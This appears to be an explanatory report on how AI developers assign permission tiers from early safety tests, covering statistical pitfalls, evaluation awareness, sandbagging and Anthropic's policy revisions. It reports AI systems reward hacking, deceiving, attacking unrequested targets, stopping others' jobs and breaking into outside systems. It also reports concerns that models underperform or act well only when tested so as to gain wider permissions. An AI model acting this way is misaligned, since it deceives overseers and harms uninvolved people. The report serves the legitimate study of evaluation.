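Whether a 1.2% chance of unfitness is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the chance that a system is unfit, $B$ the benefit of giving it access if it is fit, and $C$ the loss if it is unfit. Compared with withholding access, granting it is worthwhile on average if

$$(1-p)B - pC > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the developer can accept any chance of unfitness below 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%, which the systems that passed the test don't meet.

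In the example, the 855 fit systems would bring a total benefit of 855$B$, while the 10 unfit ones would cause a loss of 990$B$. Giving all 865 access would leave the developer 135$B$ worse off than giving access to none, even though almost 99% of them are fit. The test still greatly reduced the loss, because giving access to all 1,000 systems without testing would have led to a net loss of 4,000$B$.

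A slightly better test would change the decision. If it caught 42 of the 50 unfit systems instead of 40, the chance that a system that passed was unfit would fall to 0.93%, below the limit. But a developer would struggle to show that its test's catch rate had improved from 80% to 84%, because measuring a rate of 80% to within 4 points takes nearly 400 systems known to be unfit.

Reducing the possible loss is often more practical. If capping the damage each system could do halved $C$ without reducing $B$, the limit would rise to about 2%, and the same test results would justify access.

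Of the formula's inputs, $C$ is the hardest to estimate. It should be the average loss from an unfit system, not the worst possible loss. But an average is less useful when one failure could be catastrophic, because good results from hundreds of other systems can't undo the damage. For permissions that make such a failure possible, a developer might reasonably require a lower $p$ than the formula gives.

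### Scores close to a tier boundary

Sampling error affects the tier mainly when a system is close to the boundary. Suppose a capability test assigns the stricter tier at 60 points or more, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, similar to some of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. A system with a true average of 66 will almost never score below 60. A system with a true average of 62 will score below 60 in about 9% of single runs, and one with an average of 60.5 in about 37%.

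Averaging ten runs nearly eliminates the error for the model at 62. For the model at 60.5, it reduces the chance of a false pass to about 15%. More runs would reduce that chance further, but at some point the developer would do better to apply the stricter tier because the model is too close to the threshold to classify reliably.

A different test setup can change a system's tier even when the system appears to be far from the boundary. If the boundary were at 50%, Devstral-2 would be above it in every run with one scaffold and below it in every run with the other. The 20-point safety buffer in the earlier example would cover ordinary variation between runs but not Devstral-2's 29-point gap between scaffolds, and a buffer wide enough for that gap would produce many more false holds.

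Confidence intervals can make such a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a company required stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon of 48 hours or more. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 5 to 40 hours, entirely below that threshold, if cheating counts as failure, but the estimate is far above the threshold if cheating counts as success. The interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs but not for uncertainty about how to score cheating.

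A company that chose its scoring rule after seeing these results could put the model in either tier. It should therefore fix the scaffold, the budget, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating before the test, and also publish the results under each reasonable alternative. If the alternatives lead to different tiers, the company can't choose a tier from the test alone and would need other evidence, as METR did.

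## Whether early tests measure what a tier depends on

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A test is valid for a decision if its results support that decision. It has construct validity if it measures the property the decision depends on, such as a tendency to stay within instructions. It has predictive validity if its results predict how the system will behave with the permissions it is about to receive. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

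Suppose the software company in the earlier example gives its coding agent 100 multiple-choice questions about company rules, such as whether an agent may use a password it finds in a file. The agent gets 98 right every time, so the test is repeatable. But it measures whether the agent knows the rules, and an agent that knows the rule about passwords might still break it when it can't finish the job any other way. If the company tested ten agents this way, watched them work, and found no connection between their scores and how often they broke the rules, the test would have neither kind of validity.

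A better test would leave a realistic password within the agent's reach. That would measure the right tendency, but a ten-minute test may not predict what the agent does in the sixth hour of a task. A test can also seem to predict conduct without measuring it. If each new model is more skilled and better behaved than the last, coding scores will rise with good conduct until a new model is more skilled but worse behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra is roughly such a model, since it was less prone to slacking than its predecessor but more deceptive.

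### Refusal scores and unattended work

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, combined five evaluations into one score. The score rises when a model refuses harmful requests and when it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would not rank first. One of the five evaluations tests whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to bypass its refusals.

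This is a reasonable measure of what a person can get out of a chatbot, at least for the harms the index covers, which almost everyone condemns. It is a poor guide to unattended work, where the request is usually harmless and the damage comes from steps the agent chooses. A model with a perfect score on the index could still act like the early version of Mythos Preview that stopped other people's jobs after an ordinary request to end one job.

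Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and leaves malicious tool calls to a future version, though it mentions recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals. If a buyer let a model release software overnight because it had a high "safety" score, the mistake would be the buyer's.

Refusals can be a misleading measure of safety even in conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a refusal test but fail to direct anyone to help. For an unattended agent, the nearest equivalent of a good refusal is often to stop and ask, which the Safety Index doesn't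 score.

Scoring can also change what a test measures. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic cautions that such a grader may call a response safe because it contains a warning, even if the response also contains harmful information. Graders may also favour longer answers or models from their own developer. Anthropic recommends checking the graders against human experts.

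Other published tests more closely reflect unattended work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures reward hacking, or how often models exploit flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates across 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can redirect a model with hidden instructions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on that test. An agent that reads outside web pages and works alone needs good results on both tests, and a refusal score can't replace either.

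### Ability, risk and permission to act

Capability scores are even less informative about conduct. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating business agents, gives the example of an agent that prepares a $75,000 payment. A capability test would check whether the agent filled in the payment correctly. A test for a trust tier would check whether the payment stayed unsent until the right person approved it. An agent could pass the first check and fail the second on the same task. Sure reports no experiment showing that scores under the framework predict anything, so the framework is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a way to measure it.

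Even a capability tier may rest on a test of the wrong ability. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, concludes that developers' tests don't provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs build biological weapons, partly because the tests may leave out important physical obstacles. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections, because the tests made the danger plausible. A test that may not measure the right ability can justify a precaution without showing that a model has crossed a threshold.

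In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence about automated AI research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the broader argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have measured this risk.

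Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps, but it is scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's decision about chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations and that only three gave feedback on help with chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for its higher weapons threshold since at least 28 May 2026.

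### Weak elicitation

When evaluators don't try hard enough to bring out a model's ability, the score partly reflects their effort. A 2025 forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimated their models in this way and published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. It also said that the companies often reported strong scores without explaining why these indicated safety.

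OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, which addresses part of the complaint, but elicitation can still go badly wrong. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the unfamiliar games described earlier. A developer could try several scaffolds and budgets, and also give an outside team two weeks to beat the official score. If the team raised it from 40 to 70, the original result would have been a poor basis for a capability tier.

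Alignment tests also need a kind of elicitation, since an agent that is never strongly tempted to misbehave will have a clean record. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for situations that make a model misbehave, alongside fixed tests and observation of the model in use. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is, because the agents pick situations that produce bad results.

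### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the concern in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that a model could do this on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. It might do so to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring.

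Tier schemes make this measurement problem worse by attaching consequences to the score. A model that pursued wider permissions would have reason to look weak on capability tests and obedient on alignment tests. Repeating the tests wouldn't expose this, since the model could underperform every time.

Evaluators can compare a suspiciously low score with the model's scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills, and with the scores of earlier snapshots of the model. A sharp drop in one dangerous subject while related skills improve would deserve investigation. Evaluators can also train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. None of these checks is conclusive, because a model can have an ordinary weakness in one subject, and further training can teach a new skill or reveal one the model already had.

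### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be under test. The published figures for it measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, rising to 20.6% | Written reasoning that mentions a possible test | An experimental OpenAI training run |
| 29% | Internal signs that the model considered it might be under test | Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview |
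| 43% | Internal signs connecting the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made | Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the rise to 20.6% in September 2025. The measure increased tenfold within one training run, so an unchanged test can become less realistic to a model during training. But the measure relies on written reasoning, so it misses anything the model doesn't put into words.

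Anthropic got its 29% for Mythos Preview by analysing the model's internal workings, which can reveal awareness that the model never writes down. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20.6%, because the models, the test scenarios and the evidence that counted as awareness were all different. Researchers can also misinterpret a model's internal signs.

The 43% is defined more strictly than the 29%. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that internal signs connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice or action. By the same measure, the figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These three figures and the 43% are more comparable with one another than with the 29%, though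 Anthropic may have changed the audit's scenarios between models.

A developer can't use any of these percentages to work out how far to adjust a test result, because a model might notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether test awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

#### Tests compared with production

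OpenAI has made one of the few direct comparisons between test results and conduct in real use, measuring how often models respected warnings. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test and what it rewards, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the models believe the test is for. For instance, a model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle might try to get past it.

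Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them, but it did not reliably estimate how often each would misbehave. Suppose three models respect warnings in 80%, 88% and 94% of test cases and in 95%, 97% and 99% of real ones. The test ranks them correctly, but a developer with a pass mark of 95% would hold back all three. If the next generation behaved better in tests than in use, some models could pass the test but fall below 95% in use.

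This is encouraging for claims that a new model behaves better than the last one, but less so for trust tiers, which usually depend on whether a model is good enough and not only on whether it has improved. OpenAI's comparison also covers only one kind of conduct, and conduct in production may reflect easier situations as well as better behaviour.

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and run them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep improving it. Evaluators can also suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Publishing the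 size of that change for every model would answer much of cheema's complaint.

### Contamination by published test items

If test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. A model with internet access can also find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of the 11, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

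The effect was small in that case, but nobody could have known this without the second run. Removing answers from a model that has memorised them is much harder, so evaluators need fresh questions, such as the newer browser flaws OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test, which leads to unnecessary restrictions, but it can make a model look better behaved than it is on an alignment test, which leads to permissions the model should not have. A model may also learn to recognise published alignment scenarios as tests. A developer can tolerate some contamination in a quick capability screen, because the mistake is on the cautious side, but should keep a private set of scenarios for deciding whether an agent may work alone.

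### Tests shorter and simpler than real work

Many safety tests consist of a single question and answer. Anthropic argues that people draw harmful information out of a model gradually, so one that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. In Kumari's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless by itself. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user, and gives a failing grade if any response in the conversation is inappropriate.

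An agent's session is harder to imitate because it can run for hours and involve many systems. This is partly why the 24-hour review missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Evaluators have to choose between real and simulated surroundings, as two AISI studies illustrate.

In July 2026, AISI reported finding 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%, which is the better figure for estimating how often a run goes wrong because one run can contain several actions. The actions were real, so there is no doubt that the agent would take them outside a simulation. But the sample is small, and if the runs were independent, the results are consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The rate in an employee's ordinary work could also be different.

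AISI ran its September study entirely in simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's automatic cyber filters and counted how often the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation lets evaluators study such behaviour without harming anyone and give two models the same opportunity to attack.

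The result is strong evidence that Astra shouldn't work unsupervised in similar conditions without other controls. The 29% attack rate can't be assumed for an ordinary customer's agent, because customers get a version with filters and most tasks offer no opportunity to attack. Evaluators could also count attempted attacks, to separate Astra's inclination to attack from its greater skill. The wording of the instructions affects the result too, as it did in the AISI exercises described earlier.

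Greater realism also makes tests more dangerous to run. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. The pause was sensible, but it removed some of the most relevant evidence for letting an agent use the internet alone. Until simulations improve, a developer can get part of that evidence from short, closely watched sessions with access to a few approved sites. The results would be much better evidence for allowing longer sessions on those sites than for allowing open access.

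### Changes after the test

A valid test of one snapshot may be a poor test of the system people end up using. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview 42 days after it gave staff access to an early version in February. Anthropic says the card's evaluations used the final snapshot with its safeguards unless otherwise noted. The final model's good results therefore couldn't have informed the February decision, and they don't describe the versions staff used in between.

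Filters around a model can change its results as much as further training. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a filter may block a request before the model answers, but it tests models with openly available weights without such filters. Its ranking is a fair comparison of the products as they come, but it doesn't isolate how the models themselves behave. AISI's study of Astra, by contrast, left out filters that ordinary users would have.

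One remedy is to test the configured agent that will receive the permissions, including its filters. Developers change the configuration and filters too often to repeat every test each time, but they can run a short set of the most relevant tests after any change and repeat the full set if the results change noticeably.

### What an unfit system would have scored

Passing a test is evidence of fitness only if unfit systems are less likely to pass. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticized Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 on this basis, suggesting that a deceptive and misaligned model might have produced the same results. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 was such a model, but found little in the card to support that doubt.

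Bayes' rule makes the objection precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unfit} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{fit})}{P(\text{unfit})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fit})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfit})}.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 950 were fit and 50 unfit, so the odds of fitness were 19 to 1 before the test. Fit systems passed 90% of the time and unfit ones 20%, which raised the odds after a pass to 85.5 to 1. If half the unfit systems that the test used to catch now recognised it and behaved well during it, unfit systems would pass 60% of the time, and the odds after a pass would be only 28.5 to 1. If unfit systems passed as often as fit ones, the odds would stay at 19 to 1 and the test would be useless, even if the scores were high.

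Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, makes a similar criticism of more recent assessments. Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk, but that conclusion depends on the assessment being good enough to find them. Redwood Research argues that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games strongly support the claim that such an assessment is reliable. But it also says that a coherent misaligned goal might survive training only in a model that is very good at acting covertly. If so, good evidence that a model lacked this ability would make a hidden goal less likely, even if the alignment tests were imperfect.

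Behaviour that the tests missed gives a more direct check on them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some low-severity misaligned behaviours that the alignment assessment hadn't caught. METR inferred that there might be others nobody had detected, and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. A developer can use such misses to estimate roughly how much its tests catch. If ten kinds of misconduct eventually come to light and the early tests found six, those tests caught at most 60% of the kinds that existed, since some may still be undiscovered.

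## Why an early tier is hard to change

Developers often discover what their early tests missed by putting a system to work and watching it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They never observe a system that fails its test in this way, so if the test was wrong, they are unlikely to find out.

### Missing evidence at higher tiers

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem (a label is the true outcome of a case). *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, who must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

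The version in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) closely resembles a permission tier. A decision-maker calculates a score $f(X)$ from what it knows about a case, and observes the outcome $Y$ only if

$$f(X) \geq \tau.$$

For the software company's coding agent, $X$ is the evidence from early tests, $\tau$ is the pass mark for Tier 3 (unattended changes), and $Y$ is whether the agent proves fit for that work.

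In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the test passed 10 unfit systems and held back 95 fit ones. The 10 will probably do damage eventually, and the company will then learn that they were unfit. But it can't tell the 95 fit systems from the 40 unfit ones that were also held back, because none of them has a record at the higher tier. Its files will eventually contain up to 10 false passes and no false holds. A manager who read them might reasonably raise the pass mark. Suppose the new mark holds back five more unfit systems and 100 more fit ones. Visible failures would fall from 10 to five and the 100 extra false holds would go unrecorded, so the change would look like a complete success.

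Even a false pass can take a while to detect. An agent that does serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, and completes 200 tasks a day, will run for 50 days on average before the first incident. Tomašev and colleagues note that trust in automation is fragile and that people quickly withdraw it after an unexpected error. When an agent has been held back by mistake, no equally striking event prompts anyone to promote it.

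A record at one tier can still provide some evidence about behavior at the next. A year of reading code at Tier 1 gives the company little evidence of how the coding agent would use the keys to live systems. A year at Tier 2 is more informative, because the agent proposes changes and the company can see what it would have released. But a person reviews every change at that tier, so the company still hasn't seen how the agent behaves without review.

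#### Filling the gap

One possible remedy is to study the systems that passed and give more weight to those that most resemble the ones held back. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections of this kind often fail, even when the data include everything relevant to the decision. Reweighting needs at least a few known outcomes for each kind of case, and a strict pass mark leaves no outcomes for systems that scored below it. The paper suggests using cases on which experts consistently agree. A company could ask several engineers to judge each agent it holds back, but if none of them has seen such an agent work unattended, their agreement might only reflect shared caution.

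Other organisations can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that when one decision-maker rejects a case, another might have accepted it. If a rival company already lets the same agent release changes unattended, that company's experience is useful, though its tools and passwords will differ. This only works while companies disagree, because if they all adopted the same pass mark, none of them would learn anything about the agents below it.

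The most direct remedy is exploration: accepting a small expected loss now to get information that will improve later decisions. Suppose Tier 3 access would earn the software company $10,000 a month if the agent is fit and cost it $190,000 a month if it isn't, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is unfit. The company would lose $10,000 a month on average by granting full access (0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $190,000), so it refuses, and because it has learned nothing a month later, it refuses again.

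If the company instead tries the agent on 1% of its customers for a month, with gains and losses reduced in proportion, it loses $100 on average. If the trial reliably exposes an unfit agent, the company has a 90% chance of ending up with an agent that earns $10,000 a month. A company that judged each month separately would reject the trial because the trial month loses money on average.

If the trial exposed only half of unfit agents, a clean month would reduce the chance that an agent is unfit from 10% to 5.3%. Full access breaks even at 5%, so the company would need a second trial.

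Exploration also requires keeping any damage from the trial small. A developer can limit a software release to 1% of customers, but it can't safely test whether a model helps people make weapons by giving 1% of the public an unrestricted version.

Capability tiers can stay uncertain for a long time. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. The protections also limit the evidence, because when filters block requests for help with weapons, nobody can learn from ordinary use how much help the model would have given.

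### Dependence on a tier

Once a system has wide permissions, people arrange their work around them. Suppose the software company promotes its agent to Tier 3 and moves its reviewers to other jobs. To return to Tier 2, it would have to find people at short notice to do more than 13 hours of reviewing a day. If this disruption would cost $30,000, the company would need much stronger evidence of unfitness to demote the agent than to refuse to promote it. It would promote the agent only if the chance that it was unfit were below 5%. Looking one month ahead, it would demote the agent only if that chance were above 20%, the point at which the expected monthly loss reaches $30,000.

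At 15%, keeping the agent at Tier 3 loses $20,000 a month on average, so demotion would pay for itself within two months. A manager who looks only at the coming month will still put off demotion, and can repeat that mistake every month.

The sums are much larger for a major developer. Anthropic's alliance with the accounting firm KPMG makes Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a critic's list of the company's commitments that includes $500 billion in computing deals. A developer with such obligations has a strong reason to avoid any finding that would force it to withdraw a widely used model.

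A model is easier to hold back before anyone uses it. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, its recently listed shares were up 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but the delay took nothing away from existing customers. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer relied on it. This is a practical argument for starting with narrow permissions, since a developer can widen them later if they prove too cautious, without breaking anyone's workflow.

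### Labels that pass to successors

A new version of a system often keeps its predecessor's tier because full testing is slow and the two are usually similar. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy says the company will probably analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment in current ones would probably have been noticed. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

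A predecessor's record is a reasonable starting point for setting a new model's tier, but OpenAI's model for long tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra both behaved worse than their predecessors in important ways. If either had inherited its predecessor's permissions, its tier would have been based on the better behavior of an earlier model.

Small changes can also compound. Suppose a developer retests a model only when its training compute is at least four times that of the previous version. Five updates of 1.5 times each would produce a 7.6-fold increase without triggering a test. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by measuring from the last fully tested model. The policy also set a six-month limit for other accumulated improvements, which had been three months until October 2024. A longer interval leaves more time for each assessment but keeps an old tier in place longer.

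Fine-tuned variants and new scaffolds raise the same problem, and are easier to overlook because the model's name may not change. Customers who fine-tune a model on their own documents might change its behavior, and a different scaffold changed Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points. If the software company made either change, users would still call its coding agent "the Tier 3 agent".

### Thresholds that go out of date

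A threshold is useful only while some systems fall on each side of it. If a share $q$ of systems pass a test, the average information in a result, measured in bits, is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A test that half of all systems pass provides one bit of information per result, the same as a fair coin toss. If the next generation is more capable and 99% pass, the same test provides only 0.08 bits per result, and the resulting tier gives almost no information about how one system differs from another.

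Anthropic has had to change several of its thresholds. One of the original triggers for ASL-3 was a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't need such strict protections, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompted further testing. In February 2026 it replaced two thresholds for AI research with one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. By August it had updated that threshold again, along with the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

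An outdated list of risks can matter as much as an outdated score. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the February version of the policy removed even the earlier references to cyber operations, without explaining why. On the day that version took effect, Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview. It later had to restrict outside access to the model without a rule that covered the situation.

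### Who pays for a tier that is stuck

If permissions stay too narrow, the developer gets less value from the system and users get less help. At the software company, customers wait longer for bug fixes and probably never learn that the system's permissions caused the delay.

If permissions stay too wide, much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision, as it did on Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A company that counts only its own losses will accept more risk when it chooses a tier. Suppose the software company would bear only a fifth of the $190,000 monthly loss from an unfit agent, or $38,000, while its customers bore the rest. Tier 3 access would be worthwhile for the company up to a 21% chance that the agent is unfit, but the limit is 5% when customers' losses are included. At a 10% chance, the company would promote an agent that does more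 harm than good on average.

Narrow permissions also deprive customers of benefits, and a company that ignored this would be too strict. But a developer is likely to hear more from people who want wider permissions than from those who would bear the risk. Sales teams notice lost customers quickly, and customers can complain about a feature they can't use, while someone whose data an agent might delete next year doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about.

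### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules have advantages, even though early tiers are often wrong. If a company can revise a tier whenever it sees fit, it can relax the tier for bad reasons as well as correct mistakes.

Early tiers are predictable, so people can prepare for them. Anthropic's promise to make its models resist jailbreaks under ASL-3 required work from many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, others dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who hosted the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like its scaling policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. His view is somewhat more credible because he led the later move away from rigid commitments.

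Fixed rules also help a company resist commercial pressure when a finished model is waiting for release and each small exception can look reasonable. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, the director of METR, warned after the February change that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect. If a company raises its acceptable chance of unfitness from 5% to 10%, one percentage point at a time, no single step seems alarming, but the risk it accepts has doubled.

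A rule set in advance is harder to game because a company can't choose a scoring method after seeing which one suits it. The company can still game the measurements, or meet the letter of the rule while ignoring its purpose. Karnofsky thinks this is more likely when the people carrying out a rule find it unreasonable, and that commitments work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable.

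### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the 2023 commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Neither condition would apply in a close race against less careful companies.

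Karnofsky gives another reason, which is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would put them over the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protections against state-backed attackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to have them ready without a pause that could last years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company great damage. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but if he is right about the pressure, the strict consequences of crossing a threshold had begun to make the evaluations less reliable.

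Critics objected that Anthropic kept its rule only until it was about to become difficult to follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he credits the company for saying so before it had to act. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they couldn't back out of when it became difficult. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

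The earlier policy, version 2, had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. thezvi objects that Anthropic may now cross a threshold first. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter goes further and argues that the real condition was always whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the policy.

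Karnofsky replies that changing the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year. This counts against the idea that Anthropic rewrote the policy to release one particular model. It doesn't answer the broader criticism, because he also gives the approaching thresholds as a reason for the change. Anthropic followed the old policy when it required the ASL-3 protections, which were difficult but feasible, and replaced it before it could require a long pause. This suggests that a company's own rule can make it do things its leaders find unpleasant, but probably not something they consider a serious mistake.

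Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were less troubled by the loss of the pause than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an openly weaker policy to one the company wouldn't follow, but worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

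Anthropic later chose to slow down. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause in general releases. Both accounts show that a company without a binding commitment to pause can still delay a model. But six weeks is much less than the years Karnofsky feared, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required a much greater sacrifice.

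### Revising a tier and revising the scheme

A developer revises a system's tier after learning something new about the system, and revises the scheme by changing the rule that assigns tiers. Either revision can give the same agent the same new permissions, but the two need different evidence.

Suppose the coding agent scores 98.5% against a pass mark of 99%. If it then scores 99.4% on longer and more realistic tests, the company has a reason to promote it. If the company instead lowers the pass mark to 98%, the agent moves up although nobody has learned anything new about it. The lower mark might still be right, but the company would need to show that agents scoring between 98% and 99% generally work safely at Tier 3, and it won't have that evidence unless it has let some of them work at that tier.

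A company can check a rule change by applying the old and new rules to every system it has tested and publishing the cases where they assign different tiers. If a new pass mark changes the tier of only one agent, and that agent is due for release next week, people have good reason to be suspicious of the change.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied an existing rule to new evidence about a model when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. In February 2026, it changed the rules themselves. It then revised its policy four more times by 8 July, making as many revisions in under five months as in the previous 29 months. Frequent revision lets a company fix outdated thresholds sooner, but it makes the company's findings harder to compare over time. If a company reports that a model is below a threshold and later reports the same about its successor, readers have to check whether the threshold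 was the same both times.

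## Rules for re-testing, promotion and demotion

A developer who wants to be able to correct a wrong tier has to decide in advance when staff will review it and how much evidence is needed to change it. An old result stays in force by default if nobody has to review it. Staff who can reopen it whenever they like, with no set standard of evidence, can keep testing until they get the answer they want.

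### Four reasons to reassess

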